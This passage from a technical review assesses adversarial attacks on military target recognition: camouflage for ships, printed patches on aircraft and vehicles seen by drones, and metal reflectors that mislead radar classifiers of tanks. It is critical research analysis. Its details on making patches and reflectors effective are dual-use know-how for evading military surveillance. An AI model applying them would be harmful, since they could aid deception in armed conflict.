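Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, degraded the patterns in various ways before testing the classifier on the ships. The more they degraded the patterns, the less often the classifier was wrong. The team's later paper adds that the patterns withstood noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution, but gives no figures for this.

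The toy classifier from the first section suggests a reason. In that example, a patch that changed 200 pixels by 0.5 each lowered the tank's score from +6 to −4. If the paint fades halfway back to the original colour, the patch lowers the score by only 5, and the classifier outputs "tank" again. Adding random noise of 0.5 to the patched pixels typically changes the score by only about 0.7, so the classifier still outputs "truck". Lower resolution averages out fine light and dark details.

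The FFI team degraded only the patterns, so its result applies more directly to faded or dirty paint than to haze, which reduces the contrast of both the ship and the pattern. Early results suggested that a generator can learn more robust patterns if the researchers add such degradation during training.

The FFI experiments were entirely digital, as was a more recent test on ships seen from above. In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked three sizes of YOLOv5 that detect both civilian and military ships. Their patches succeeded in 49 to 58 per cent of cases against the detector they were computed on, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for random patches. Success was modestly lower against the other two sizes, at 31 to 50 per cent, but all three detectors belong to one family and were trained on the same images. Liu and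 colleagues suggest that patches work less well on ships than on everyday images because ships are large, so a comparatively small patch leaves most of their identifying features uncovered.

### Aircraft on the ground and in the air

Parked aircraft are convenient for this research. From directly above, aircraft of a given type have nearly the same outline and vary only in direction and size in the image, which software can imitate by rotating and scaling the patch. Wings are broad and fairly flat, so a square pasted onto the picture is a reasonable stand-in for a sheet laid on a wing. The aircraft also stay still on ground that their owner controls, which would give a crew time to lay out a pattern.

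Overhead images of aircraft are plentiful too, although DOTA puts fighters and airliners into a single class. Adhikari and colleagues leave open whether separate patterns for the two would work better. Newer collections would allow such a test. Four of the seven classes in RarePlanes are military-related, but *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) predicts that detectors will struggle with them because they contain few examples. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) trains detectors for small satellites on HRPlanesV2, which has 17,814 labelled military aircraft, 8,603 civil ones and 4,457 helicopters.

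Patches also have little room in these images. In HRPlanesV2, 27 per cent of the military aircraft and 62 per cent of the civil ones each fill less than 1 per cent of the image. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, 1 per cent is a 64 by 64 pixel square, and a patch a tenth as wide would be about 6 pixels across. Digital experiments account for this by shrinking the patch with the aircraft, but they leave out much of what happens between a real wing and the sensor. Shrestha and colleagues point out that most evidence for patches in aerial imagery is digital. They detected no effect when they printed their own decals for vehicles.

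There is even less evidence for aircraft in flight. A camera or a missile's seeker may see the side, nose or underside, and the view changes within seconds. A loose sheet would blow off, so the pattern would have to be paint or film that follows the curves of the fuselage. Wise and Plested included aircraft in the air among their five photographs and rotated the pictures 90 degrees to imitate a steep climb or dive, but rotating a photograph doesn't show any new surfaces. They suggest computing one pattern for the underside, using only pictures of the aircraft in the sky, and another for the top, which a drone may see whether the aircraft is in flight or on the ground.

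Wise and Plested also propose making a missile's software mistake an aircraft for a person. They reason that the Geneva Conventions protect pilots who have ejected, so designers will presumably program anti-aircraft missiles not to attack people. The same body of law forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting such protection, and Wise and Plested don't discuss whether their idea would break that rule.

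## Printed patches on vehicles filmed from above

Two research teams printed adversarial patches, put them on or around vehicles and filmed them from above. An Australian team found that the patches sharply lowered a detector's scores, while a team at RAND found that they almost completely failed. The physical results in a 2026 South Korean study come from the Australian footage, so their apparent agreement with the Australian finding is not independent confirmation. All the vehicles were civilian cars, so none of this work tests patches on military vehicles.

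### Cars in a street and a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from YOLOv3. They took a version trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on Cars Overhead With Context (COWC), a public set of overhead pictures of cars. They then tested their attacks on a side street, filmed from a tenth floor 40 metres up, and in a car park with about 400 spaces, filmed from a drone at 60 metres.

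The team computed separate patches for each place, using 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park, taken from the same heights. One design went on the car's roof. The other was a set of strips on the ground around the car, so that the owner could drive into the pattern without altering the car.

The optimisation balances lowering the highest objectness score in the image against keeping the pattern printable and smooth, as in the Dutch experiment with aircraft. These aims conflict because the pattern that works best on a screen may be a fine, garish speckle that neither the printer nor the camera would preserve. To prepare the patch for outdoor use, the software randomly varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast, and in some runs also simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn colours.

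The table shows how far objectness scores fell. The first two columns are for patterns that the team pasted into test photographs, and the last is for footage of printed patches. All the computed patches come from runs without simulated weather, and the team printed patches only from those runs.

| | Random pattern, digital | Computed patch, digital | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof, street | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
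| Around the car, street | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| On the roof, car park | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the roof patch worked about as well in print as on the screen. This is good evidence that a printed pattern can survive being filmed from 40 metres. (The team calculated the digital and physical falls slightly differently, so small differences between them mean little.)

The car park results are much weaker evidence. The scores of the white and grey cars fell by 25 and 49 per cent, less than the 51 per cent fall that a random pattern caused digitally. Du and colleagues did not film a printed random pattern, so the computed pattern may have worked no better than a random one on those two cars. The blue car's score fell by 79 per cent, but it started visibly lower than the others'. The blue car also stood in the shade and the other two in the sun, so its larger fall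 could be due to the light, the car or both.

On the street, which allows a better comparison of lighting, the grey car's score fell by 75 per cent in both sun and shade, and the white car's fell by 72 per cent in sun and 80 per cent in shade. The patches worked slightly less well on moving cars than on most parked ones. The team did not film every combination, partly because drone flights required approval from the aviation authorities.

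Without patches, many of the cars scored above 0.9. A fall of 75 per cent takes such a car to about 0.23, well below the 0.5 threshold the team used in preparing its data. A fall of 25 per cent leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still finds it. These figures are also averages over many frames. An average of 0.3 could mean 0.3 in every frame, or it could mean 0.9 in a third of them and zero in the rest, in which case the detector would still find the car a third of the time.

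The team filmed 5,783 frames with patches (just under four minutes at 25 frames a second) and 1,568 without (about one minute). The footage covers only three cars in two places, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it provides far less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

### A Jeep in the Mojave desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes RAND's test. A drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), twice the height of the Australian drone. The paper doesn't give the number of frames. Bright sun caused glare on the Jeep, which also threw up dust and was partly hidden by trees at times.

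Hartnett and colleagues used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The other three were trained further, one each on satellite images from the public xView dataset, aerial images from COWC, and RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. None was trained on images of this Jeep. The researchers accepted this mismatch because they expect many real users to run lightly adapted models in unfamiliar surroundings.

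RAND's optimisation has a different objective from the Australian one. It raises the detector's entire training loss, which combines errors in the object's class, in whether an object is present and in the position of its box. It has no penalty for abrupt changes or unprintable colours, and only keeps pixel values within the range an image can hold. The resulting patch works mostly as a decoy. The detector draws many false boxes on it and sometimes misses real objects nearby.

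In digital tests, the smaller of RAND's two patch sizes lowered the Humvee detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, while an untrained patch of the same size had no effect. The COWC detector's mAP fell from 0.45 to 0.19, compared with 0.40 for the untrained patch. The xView detector had an mAP of only 0.05 even without a patch. But the Humvee detector's average recall hardly changed, going from 0.77 to 0.74 with the smaller patch and 0.73 with the larger. It still boxed most of the Humvees, among many false boxes. Some of the correct boxes may have had confidence scores too low to be shown to an analyst, since this measure of recall counts up to 100 boxes per image. In RAND's report on operational feasibility, Zhang and colleagues write that digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero for all three retrained models, but they measured this by mAP.

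Hartnett and colleagues then fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. The detector drew no false boxes on the patches and still boxed the Jeep, which the xView version labelled as a truck.

They checked whether they had made a mistake in preparing the patches. Close-up phone photographs of the patches produced many false boxes, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. Pasting a pattern digitally into a desert image also worked. The patterns themselves were therefore effective, but stopped working somewhere between the print and the drone's camera. However, a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached also produced no false boxes on the patches, so they could fail even when photographed from closer than a drone.

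The feasibility report gives a slightly more favourable account of the patches. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors at around 100 feet, where the Jeep was detected as two objects instead of one, but stopped working above roughly that height. The two accounts may be compatible, because splitting the Jeep's box doesn't hide the Jeep and isn't what the patches were meant to do. Zhang and colleagues show example frames but don't say how often the patches disturbed the detectors. They also don't report filming a printed random pattern for comparison, so any bright sheet on the roof might have had the same effect.

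### Why the results differ

The drones' different heights can't fully explain the difference in results, because the Australian patches worked at 40 metres and at least partly at 60, while RAND's lost what little effect they had at about 30. The lenses may also have differed, but Hartnett and colleagues don't describe theirs.

They suspect that the main cause was scale. Du and colleagues pasted their patches onto cars at roughly the size that the print would have in the scene. RAND's smaller patch was 160 pixels wide, and in an xView image each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. The patch was therefore computed as though it were

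$$160 \times 0.3 \text{ m} = 48 \text{ m}$$

wide, while the largest prints measured 4 feet, or 1.2 metres, 40 times less. The drone's camera recorded finer detail than a satellite, which made up for some of this difference, but the paper doesn't establish how much.

A further digital test showed how sensitive the patches were to size. In Hartnett and colleagues' example, shrinking either the patch or the image around it to 89.5 per cent of its size eliminated the effect. RAND varied the size at random while computing one of its patches, but saw no improvement. It did not vary the angle or brightness for any of them, although the attack's designers had.

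Du's Australian patches were also made for the place where they were used, whereas RAND computed its patches on large collections of images from elsewhere. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much less effective a pattern becomes when it has to be more general, using a model that labels every pixel of an image. A pattern computed for a single picture stopped the model from labelling 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch as vehicle. On the same pictures, the figure was only 6.5 per cent for a pattern that had to work for many vehicles, heights and positions. Du's patches fall between these two in how general they had to be, since each had to work for many cars but only in one place and from one height.

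The type of detector probably doesn't explain the difference. When Lian and colleagues tested patches on aircraft, the patches worked better against Faster R-CNN than against YOLOv3.

The teams also measured success differently. Du and colleagues recorded any fall in the average score, while RAND looked for frames in which the detector visibly failed. The attack on the white car in the car park lowered the car's score by 25 per cent, which RAND would have counted as a failure in its desert tests.

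RAND's test is therefore weak evidence against a patch designed for the right size, place and height. Hartnett and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a successful attack but still conclude that adversarial examples are not a major threat to overhead detection. Their experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a patch which works on a screen can fail completely if an attacker prints it without preparing it for the camera. To settle the disagreement directly, researchers could put one of Du's patches and a printed random pattern on the same car and film both from increasing heights.

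### A comparison with borrowed footage

In June 2026, Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee of Incheon National University published *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They compare a patch on the roof, strips around the car, and strips on its two sides only. They conclude that the strips around the car work best on a screen, but the roof patch works best in the physical world.

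Woo and Lee's physical data appeared earlier in the work of Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites. All 11 physical results are identical, as are the heights, car colours and frame rate. Woo and Lee's totals of 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park are exactly the sums of Du's frames with and without patches. Woo and Lee nevertheless describe the filming as if it were part of their own study.

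Woo and Lee's conclusion about the physical world therefore rests on two measurements from 2021, of strips around two parked cars in the sun. The filmed patches were also Du's, so Woo and Lee never tested how much effect their own patches would lose when printed. They suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because small placement errors and changes in viewpoint alter how the strips line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but two cars are too few to confirm it.

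Shrestha and colleagues cite Du's paper as evidence that patches transfer to the physical world, and Woo and Lee's paper as evidence of a large gap between digital and physical results. Both claims come from the same footage, so treating the two papers as independent would count the same evidence twice. The gap is large for the strips and for two of the three cars in the car park, but absent for the roof patches on the street.

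### How much of the fall a random pattern explains

The digital part of Woo and Lee's study is more informative. They give the detector's mAP on images of the street as well as the fall in objectness. Without a patch, the mAP was 0.562. With patches it was:

| Position | Random pattern | Computed without simulated weather | Computed with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 0.200 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
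| Around the car | 0.273 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Two sides | 0.397 | 0.109 | 0.055 |

In the runs without simulated weather, the optimised roof patch lowered mAP by 0.502 and a random one lowered it by 0.362, or 72 per cent as much. Covering the roof with any pattern thus accounts for most of the fall. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to simple covering or placement. Their explanation fits the objectness scores, which fell by 73 per cent with the optimised roof patch and 29 per cent with the random one, but it does not fit mAP.

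Covering the car can't be the only reason random patterns lower the mAP so much, because random strips on the ground also halved it. The detector may draw false boxes on the strips, or it may rely on the usual appearance of the road around a car.

An attacker would still gain a good deal from optimising the pattern, but much less than a comparison with the bare car suggests. A random roof pattern leaves an mAP of 0.200, and the optimised one reduces this by 70 per cent. For the two arrangements of strips, the reduction is 73 per cent.

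### Two measures that disagree about weather

Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating weather during the optimisation doesn't help the attacker. They base this on the objectness scores, which fell further without simulated weather for all three positions, whether or not the test images included weather effects. On the roof, for example, they fell by 73 per cent without simulated weather and 54 per cent with it. But when measured by mAP, patches computed with simulated weather were stronger in all six comparisons.

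Both results can be correct, because mAP depends only on how the boxes rank. Suppose a detector gives every car a score of 0.9. One patch lowers these scores to 0.25, a fall of 72 per cent, but no false box scores above 0.2. The cars still rank first, so the average precision remains 1. Another patch lowers the cars' scores only to 0.41, a fall of 54 per cent, but creates many false boxes with scores of 0.5. These boxes rank above every car, so the average precision falls sharply.

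The first of these patches is better for an attacker who wants to hide a car. At a threshold of 0.3, it hides every car, while the other hides none and clutters the screen with false boxes. So Woo and Lee's preference for objectness is reasonable, but it doesn't justify ignoring the mAP results.

It is still unclear whether simulated weather helps the attacker. In the earlier Australian work, Du and colleagues also calculated average precision and found that patches computed without simulated weather were stronger by that measure as well. Their method and street were almost the same as Woo and Lee's. Chance may explain the contradiction, because the search for a pattern starts from random values and Woo and Lee report no repeated runs. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated a comparison of two kinds of patch from new random starts, the order reversed for one of their models.

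In Woo and Lee's test of the smoothness penalty, strips around the car lowered objectness by 33 per cent with no penalty, about 80 per cent with moderate penalties and 47 per cent with the strongest. The strongest penalty was less effective than the moderate ones because a very smooth pattern is almost a single colour.

The weak result without a penalty is more surprising, since a constraint normally makes a digital attack less effective. Woo and Lee say the patch lacks the regularity needed for stable physical use, but this can't explain a purely digital result. A likelier reason is that the software shrinks the pattern to fit a small image, which averages out fine detail before the detector processes it.

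### A test with stricter controls

Shrestha and colleagues' printed decals had no detectable effect, and their digital results are nearly as discouraging for an attacker. The researchers printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and restricted the optimisation to the colours the printer had produced, which were on average 46 per cent less vivid than those requested. They then compared each computed patch with an ordinary design of the same size, using simulated images of vehicles seen from heights of about 20 to 60 metres.

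The computed patches increased the failure rate of four detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points. The small detector YOLOv8n missed 3.7 per cent of the vehicles with the ordinary design, 4.1 per cent with a patch limited to measured colours, and 6.3 per cent with a patch that ignored the printer's limits. The patches added less than 2 points even for RetinaNet, the one detector to which the researchers had full access.

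Part of the difference may be that Shrestha's patches had to work on new vehicles from many angles, while Du's had to work at only one site. Shrestha's optimisation also had to deceive two different kinds of model at once and, unlike Du's, keep the patch close to an ordinary printed design.

The printed test was small. The team put scaled-down decals on die-cast model vehicles, photographed each with and without its decal, and recorded no successful attack. With no successes in $n$ attempts, the highest true success rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

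$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The team reports an upper limit of 13.3 per cent on the success rate, which corresponds to 21 attempts without a success. Its simulations had predicted a rate below that limit, 12.1 per cent. The test therefore can't show whether printing weakened the patches, because patches that worked as predicted could still have failed every time.

### How much the attackers knew

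Du and colleagues used a white-box attack, which they consider realistic if the defender uses open-source software or a detector that the attacker can reverse-engineer. They tested the filmed patches only on the detector they had used to compute them, so their results don't show whether the printed patches transfer to other detectors.

Their attacker also had hundreds of photographs of the site from the right height. An army could get these more easily than the parameters, by flying a drone over its own vehicle park. But it would have to guess the enemy drone's altitude and camera, and know in advance where its own vehicles would stop, which is easier at a depot than at the front.

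Woo and Lee make the same white-box assumption about the detector.

RAND's attacker likewise knew the models and had their training images, but the test went beyond a white-box attack. The team ran all four versions of the detector on every image of a printed patch, so it also tested each patch on the three versions it had not used to compute that patch. All four versions shared one architecture, which would normally make transfer between them easier than transfer to an unknown military system.

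If a patch works when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, that is weaker evidence that a real enemy could succeed, because the enemy may lack that knowledge. If the patch fails even under those conditions, an attacker without the model should usually do no better. This strengthens RAND's negative result, although the mismatch in scale still limits it. RAND's attacker knew the detector but had no pictures of the desert site, while Du's attacker had access to both the detector and the site.

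### What RAND expects an attack to cost

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to know too much, but their own digital test gives this argument little support. They trained a classifier on CIFAR10, the public set of small colour photographs, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. These were its accuracies:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
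| Architecture, training images and parameters | 8% |
| Architecture and training images | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Without an attack, the accuracy was 73 per cent, so even the least informed attacker caused most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this attacker did so well because the pictures in the set are so alike that an independently trained model turns out very similar. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor weakened the attack by only 2 percentage points. A real enemy would face larger differences, so the test probably understates the value of knowing the model, though it doesn't show that an attacker needs to know much.

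The physical obstacles are the stronger part of RAND's case. Zhang and colleagues compare their drone at 400 feet with a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet that observes its target from as far as 250 kilometres away. They estimate that at such distances a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field. That would rule out patches on moving vehicles and leave only fixed or nearly fixed targets.

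This estimate depends heavily on the camera. If a long lens gives the detector as many pixels on a distant truck as RAND's drone had at 100 feet, a patch on the truck's roof also covers as many pixels as it did there, apart from the effects of haze and a lower viewing angle, so distance alone doesn't require a larger patch. But RAND's detectors could still find the Jeep when the camera no longer resolved the pattern on its roof. If that is generally true, a defender can film from far enough away that the camera can't resolve the pattern but the detector can still find the vehicle.

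Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a patch that works in 99 per cent of frames would still reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. They assume that errors in different frames are independent:

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

Neighbouring frames are so similar that the errors would probably come in clusters. The vehicle might go undetected for a minute and then be detected for a full second while it turned. The average number of detections would be the same as if the errors were scattered, but tracking software would have longer gaps to bridge.

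Hartnett and colleagues computed the patches and trained the detectors on one desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. Each detector took between one and eight hours to train. Most of an attacker's expense would be in collecting suitable images, testing prints from the air and making a patch large and durable enough to use.

RAND prefers older methods of hiding objects, but Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare camouflage or decoys with patches. The feasibility report compares simple and computed attacks on software that identifies speakers by their voices. Lowering the recordings' sampling rate reduced the software's accuracy from 82 to 32 per cent, while a computed attack reduced it only to 70 per cent. However, the computed attack was designed to mislead transcription software, so the comparison is not quite fair, and it provides little evidence about vehicles.

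Zhang and colleagues also expect that an enemy would have to keep changing the pattern, because a defender who discovers it can easily retrain the detector against it. They doubt that an enemy would repaint a surface the size of a football field every few days. A crew could replace a sheet on a vehicle's roof much faster, so this argument too is strongest if the patch has to be enormous.

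## Tanks and armoured vehicles in radar images

Radar responds to the shape and material of a surface, so the colours of a printed patch have no effect on it. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) illuminates the ground with its own microwaves, which lets it work at night and through cloud and smoke. Radar satellites are also increasingly common. According to *SAIPAS*, a study of simulated attacks with metal reflectors, ICEYE was operating 48 of them in June 2025 and Capella Space 7. *SAIPAS* considers radar images a tempting target because people find them hard to read. Whoever is using the images therefore depends on software to interpret them, and an attacker has less need to be subtle.

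### From echoes to bright points

An aircraft with such a radar flies past the target and sends out a long series of identical pulses. The timing of an echo gives the distance: two points 30 centimetres apart along the line of sight return echoes two billionths of a second apart. Separating points that lie side by side is harder. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an antenna one metre long illuminates a strip about 140 metres wide at a distance of 4.5 kilometres. The software therefore combines the echoes from the whole flight path, as if one enormous antenna had received them. The smallest details that it can separate, along and across the line of sight, are

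$$\delta_{\text{along}} = \frac{c}{2B}, \qquad \delta_{\text{across}} = \frac{\lambda}{4\sin(\varphi/2)},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $B$ the range of frequencies in each pulse, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $\varphi$ the angle through which the radar views the target during its pass. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, give the values for the radar behind the best-known public images of military vehicles. They work out at 25 centimetres along the line of sight and 31 across it. The viewing angle is only 2.9 degrees, but at 4.5 kilometres that takes a flight path of about 230 metres.

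A flat metal plate acts like a mirror and usually reflects the pulse away from the radar. Where plates meet at right angles, the pulse bounces from one to the other and returns to the radar. A tank therefore appears as a few bright points, mostly on the side facing the radar, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulses don't reach. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank 7 metres long is about 23 pixels long. The grass around it looks grainy because each pixel contains many stalks whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another at random. This graininess is called speckle, and the surroundings are called clutter.

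### A test set in which the grass gives the answer away

Nearly all research on attacks against radar recognition uses one image collection, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force funded it, and Sandia National Laboratory's airborne radar gathered the images in September 1995 and November 1996, according to *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023). *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that it contains over 8,000 images of vehicles and 100 of empty ground. The ten vehicle classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image is 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle in the middle. The images show the vehicles from all sides, in steps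 of about one degree, with the radar pointing 15, 17, 30 or 45 degrees below the horizontal.

In the usual test, a network trains on the images taken at 17 degrees and has to classify those taken at 15. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right. But *SAIPAS* points out that all the images of a class show the same physical scene, and Peng and colleagues used a subset with one individual vehicle per class. In that subset, the T-72 in the test images is therefore the same tank on the same grass as in the training images, seen from 2 degrees lower.

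Researchers first showed in 2004 that recognition software can use the ground around a vehicle to identify it in a radar image. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the test with a modern network, blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image to leave only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases, against 10 per cent for guessing. Given only the central 64 by 64 pixels, it was correct in 98.5 per cent of cases.

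This shows that the class can be predicted from the ground, but a network given the whole picture might not use the ground. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight networks trained on whole images. The study replaced the vehicle, its shadow and the ground clutter with noise in every combination and calculated how much each region contributed to the score for the right class. Clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent, depending on the network. In AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the shares were 45 per cent for the vehicle, 36 for the clutter and 20 for the shadow. Pictures with a region replaced are unlike the training images, so these shares are approximate, but all eight networks clearly used the ground. The sites were all flat grassland, but Li and colleagues suggest that the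 vegetation differed in height, density and moisture.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, shows how much accuracy such a network can lose when the ground changes. It contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest settings and tested it on the other three, where its accuracy was 22.8 per cent. Blacking out the ground raised this to 30.8 per cent, so the unfamiliar background had caused some of the errors. SARATR-X, a recent model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was less accurate, at 16.8 per cent. A change in the radar's downward angle also reduced accuracy, which averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training images were 15 degrees away and 26 per cent when they were 45 degrees away.

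An enemy's software may thus misidentify a tank in a new place even without an attack. Attack success rates measured on MSTAR are a poor guide to that situation, because they come from tests on a network that is almost always right before the attack. Recognition research still relies on the old MSTAR images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, combines a deep network with a physical description of the echoes and tests the result on MSTAR.

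### Attacks borrowed from photographs

The first attacks on radar classifiers treated the radar image like any other picture. Peng and colleagues describe two studies from 2021, by Li, Huang and colleagues and by Chen, Xu and colleagues, that applied existing digital attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Both found the networks extremely vulnerable to very small perturbations. Chen's team reported that the attacks transferred well between quite different networks, and Li's team reported that more complex networks were more vulnerable.

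The wrong answers also fell mostly into a few classes. Most altered images of the D7 bulldozer were classified as a ZIL-131 truck, a ZSU-23-4 or a T-62, whichever attack or network the researchers used. In Peng and colleagues' own attack, each class was likewise mostly mistaken for two to five others. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can't choose among these classes, so the attack could get a bulldozer classified as a tank, which wouldn't help its crew.

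Peng and colleagues also tried the earlier kind of attack on eight networks, and their results complicate both of the 2021 findings. They used an iterated gradient attack with an epsilon of about 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 255, less than one grey level. It fooled MobileNetV2 every time and ShuffleNetV2 in 99 per cent of cases, but VGG11 in only 6 per cent and AConvNet in 2 per cent. VGG11 has about a hundred times as many parameters as ShuffleNetV2, so size, at least, is a poor guide to vulnerability. Perturbations this faint also rarely transferred, fooling other networks about 1 per cent of the time. Stronger ones may well transfer better. At an epsilon of 4, the same attack cut AConvNet's accuracy from 98.1 to 41.9 per cent.

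### Why nobody could build most of these changes

A hacker with access to the radar's computers could apply such perturbations directly, but a tank crew could not. No object can brighten one pixel without affecting its neighbours, because the radar's limited range of frequencies and limited flight path spread even a single metal point over several pixels, with weaker side lobes around it. To darken every second pixel of a meadow by one grey level, the crew would also have to alter the grass itself.

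The faintest perturbations are also fragile. One method that looks for the smallest effective change fooled the eight networks in 99.8 per cent of cases, but in only 0.2 per cent after Peng and colleagues blurred the images slightly. Another attack, which concentrates its changes on and around the vehicle, still succeeded in 81 per cent of cases after blurring. But it too alters the image's pixels, and surviving a blur doesn't mean that the same change could be produced with a physical object.

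### Adding reflectors instead of changing pixels

Peng and colleagues therefore let their software change only the properties of a few imaginary reflectors. They rely on a standard approximation, in which the radar echo of a scene is the sum of the echoes of separate scattering points. In simplified form,

$$E(f,\phi) = \sum_i A_i \exp\!\left(-j\,\frac{4\pi f}{c}\,(x_i\cos\phi + y_i\sin\phi)\right).$$

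Here $f$ is the frequency, $\phi$ the viewing angle, $A_i$ the strength of reflector $i$ and $x_i, y_i$ its position. The exponential describes how far the wave has advanced in its cycle when it returns from that position. The full model also includes each reflector's length and orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle.

The software uses these properties to calculate the image that the reflectors would produce and adds it to the picture of the vehicle. It then follows the gradient, as in an ordinary attack, but adjusts the reflectors rather than the pixels. It starts from 100 random arrangements for each picture and takes up to 90 steps. No reflector may be brighter than the brightest point of the vehicle.

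The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 images, 100 per class, all of which the eight networks had classified correctly beforehand. These are the success rates:

| Network | One reflector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 53.7% | 77.1% | 87.2% |
| AlexNet (most often fooled) | 67.3% | 87.4% | 93.0% |
| MobileNetV2 (least often fooled) | 39.5% | 62.8% | 74.8% |

These are white-box results. When Peng and colleagues computed arrangements of three reflectors on one network and tested them on another, the success rate averaged only 25.7 per cent. Arrangements computed on VGG11 transferred best, averaging 33 per cent. An army that doesn't know the enemy's model would therefore lose about 70 per cent of the effect, even if the enemy had trained on the same images of the same tanks.

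The attack seems to exploit more than the networks' reliance on grass. In a smaller trial, a single reflector succeeded in 45.6 per cent of cases when it started on the vehicle or in its shadow, and in 20.9 per cent when it started on the surrounding ground.

### How buildable the reflectors are

The reflectors are more realistic than pixel changes, but the experiment gives the attacker advantages that a tank crew would lack. The software computes a new arrangement for every image after the radar has taken it. A crew would have to place the reflectors beforehand, without knowing the radar's flight direction or the exact speckle of the surrounding grass.

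The most effective reflectors are very sensitive to direction. In a trial with one reflector at a time, elongated shapes, such as two plates joined along an edge, succeeded in 57.5 per cent of cases, while compact ones, such as three-sided corners, succeeded in only about 22 per cent. According to the formula for elongated shapes, a reflector one metre long returns a strong echo only within about 0.9 degrees of the direction it faces, and the radar's pass covers 2.9 degrees. If a crew misjudged the flight path by a few degrees, the reflector would add almost nothing to the image. Three-sided corners succeeded less often but respond over a much wider angle, so a crew could use them more easily when the flight path is unknown.

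The *SAIPAS* researchers raise a further objection. Peng's software may place a reflector in the vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse would reach it.

Another problem is that the attack adds reflectors to the picture by summing echo strengths. Peng and colleagues justify this step by saying that radar processing is linear, which is true of the signals but not of the pictures that the networks classify, because these contain only the strength of each echo and not its position in the wave cycle. If a pixel has an echo of strength 1 and a reflector adds one of 0.5, the true result can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas adding strengths always gives 1.5. The error is small where the reflector falls on a dark part of the image, but can be large on the hull.

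Part of the effect may arise because software often scales each radar image to its brightest pixel, so one very bright reflector dims everything else. When Peng and colleagues let a single reflector exceed the vehicle's brightest point by half a decibel, about 6 per cent in amplitude, the attack's average success rate rose from 45.6 to 69 per cent. A defender could remove this advantage by scaling the images differently.

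Even a perfect arrangement of reflectors would only change the label, as in the attack on the South Korean helicopter classifier. The extra reflectors would probably make the vehicle easier to find in a larger scene, so this kind of attack might help an army pass its tanks off as trucks, but not hide them.

### Training a network against reflectors

As a defence, Peng and colleagues propose adding adversarial reflectors to the training images, so that the network learns to give the right answer despite them. They retrained AConvNet in this way with a cheaper version of their attack. For comparison, they trained another copy against an ordinary pixel perturbation. The table gives the accuracy of each:

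| Test images | Normal training | Trained against reflectors | Trained against pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One reflector | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two reflectors | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three reflectors | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel perturbation (epsilon 4 out of 255) | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

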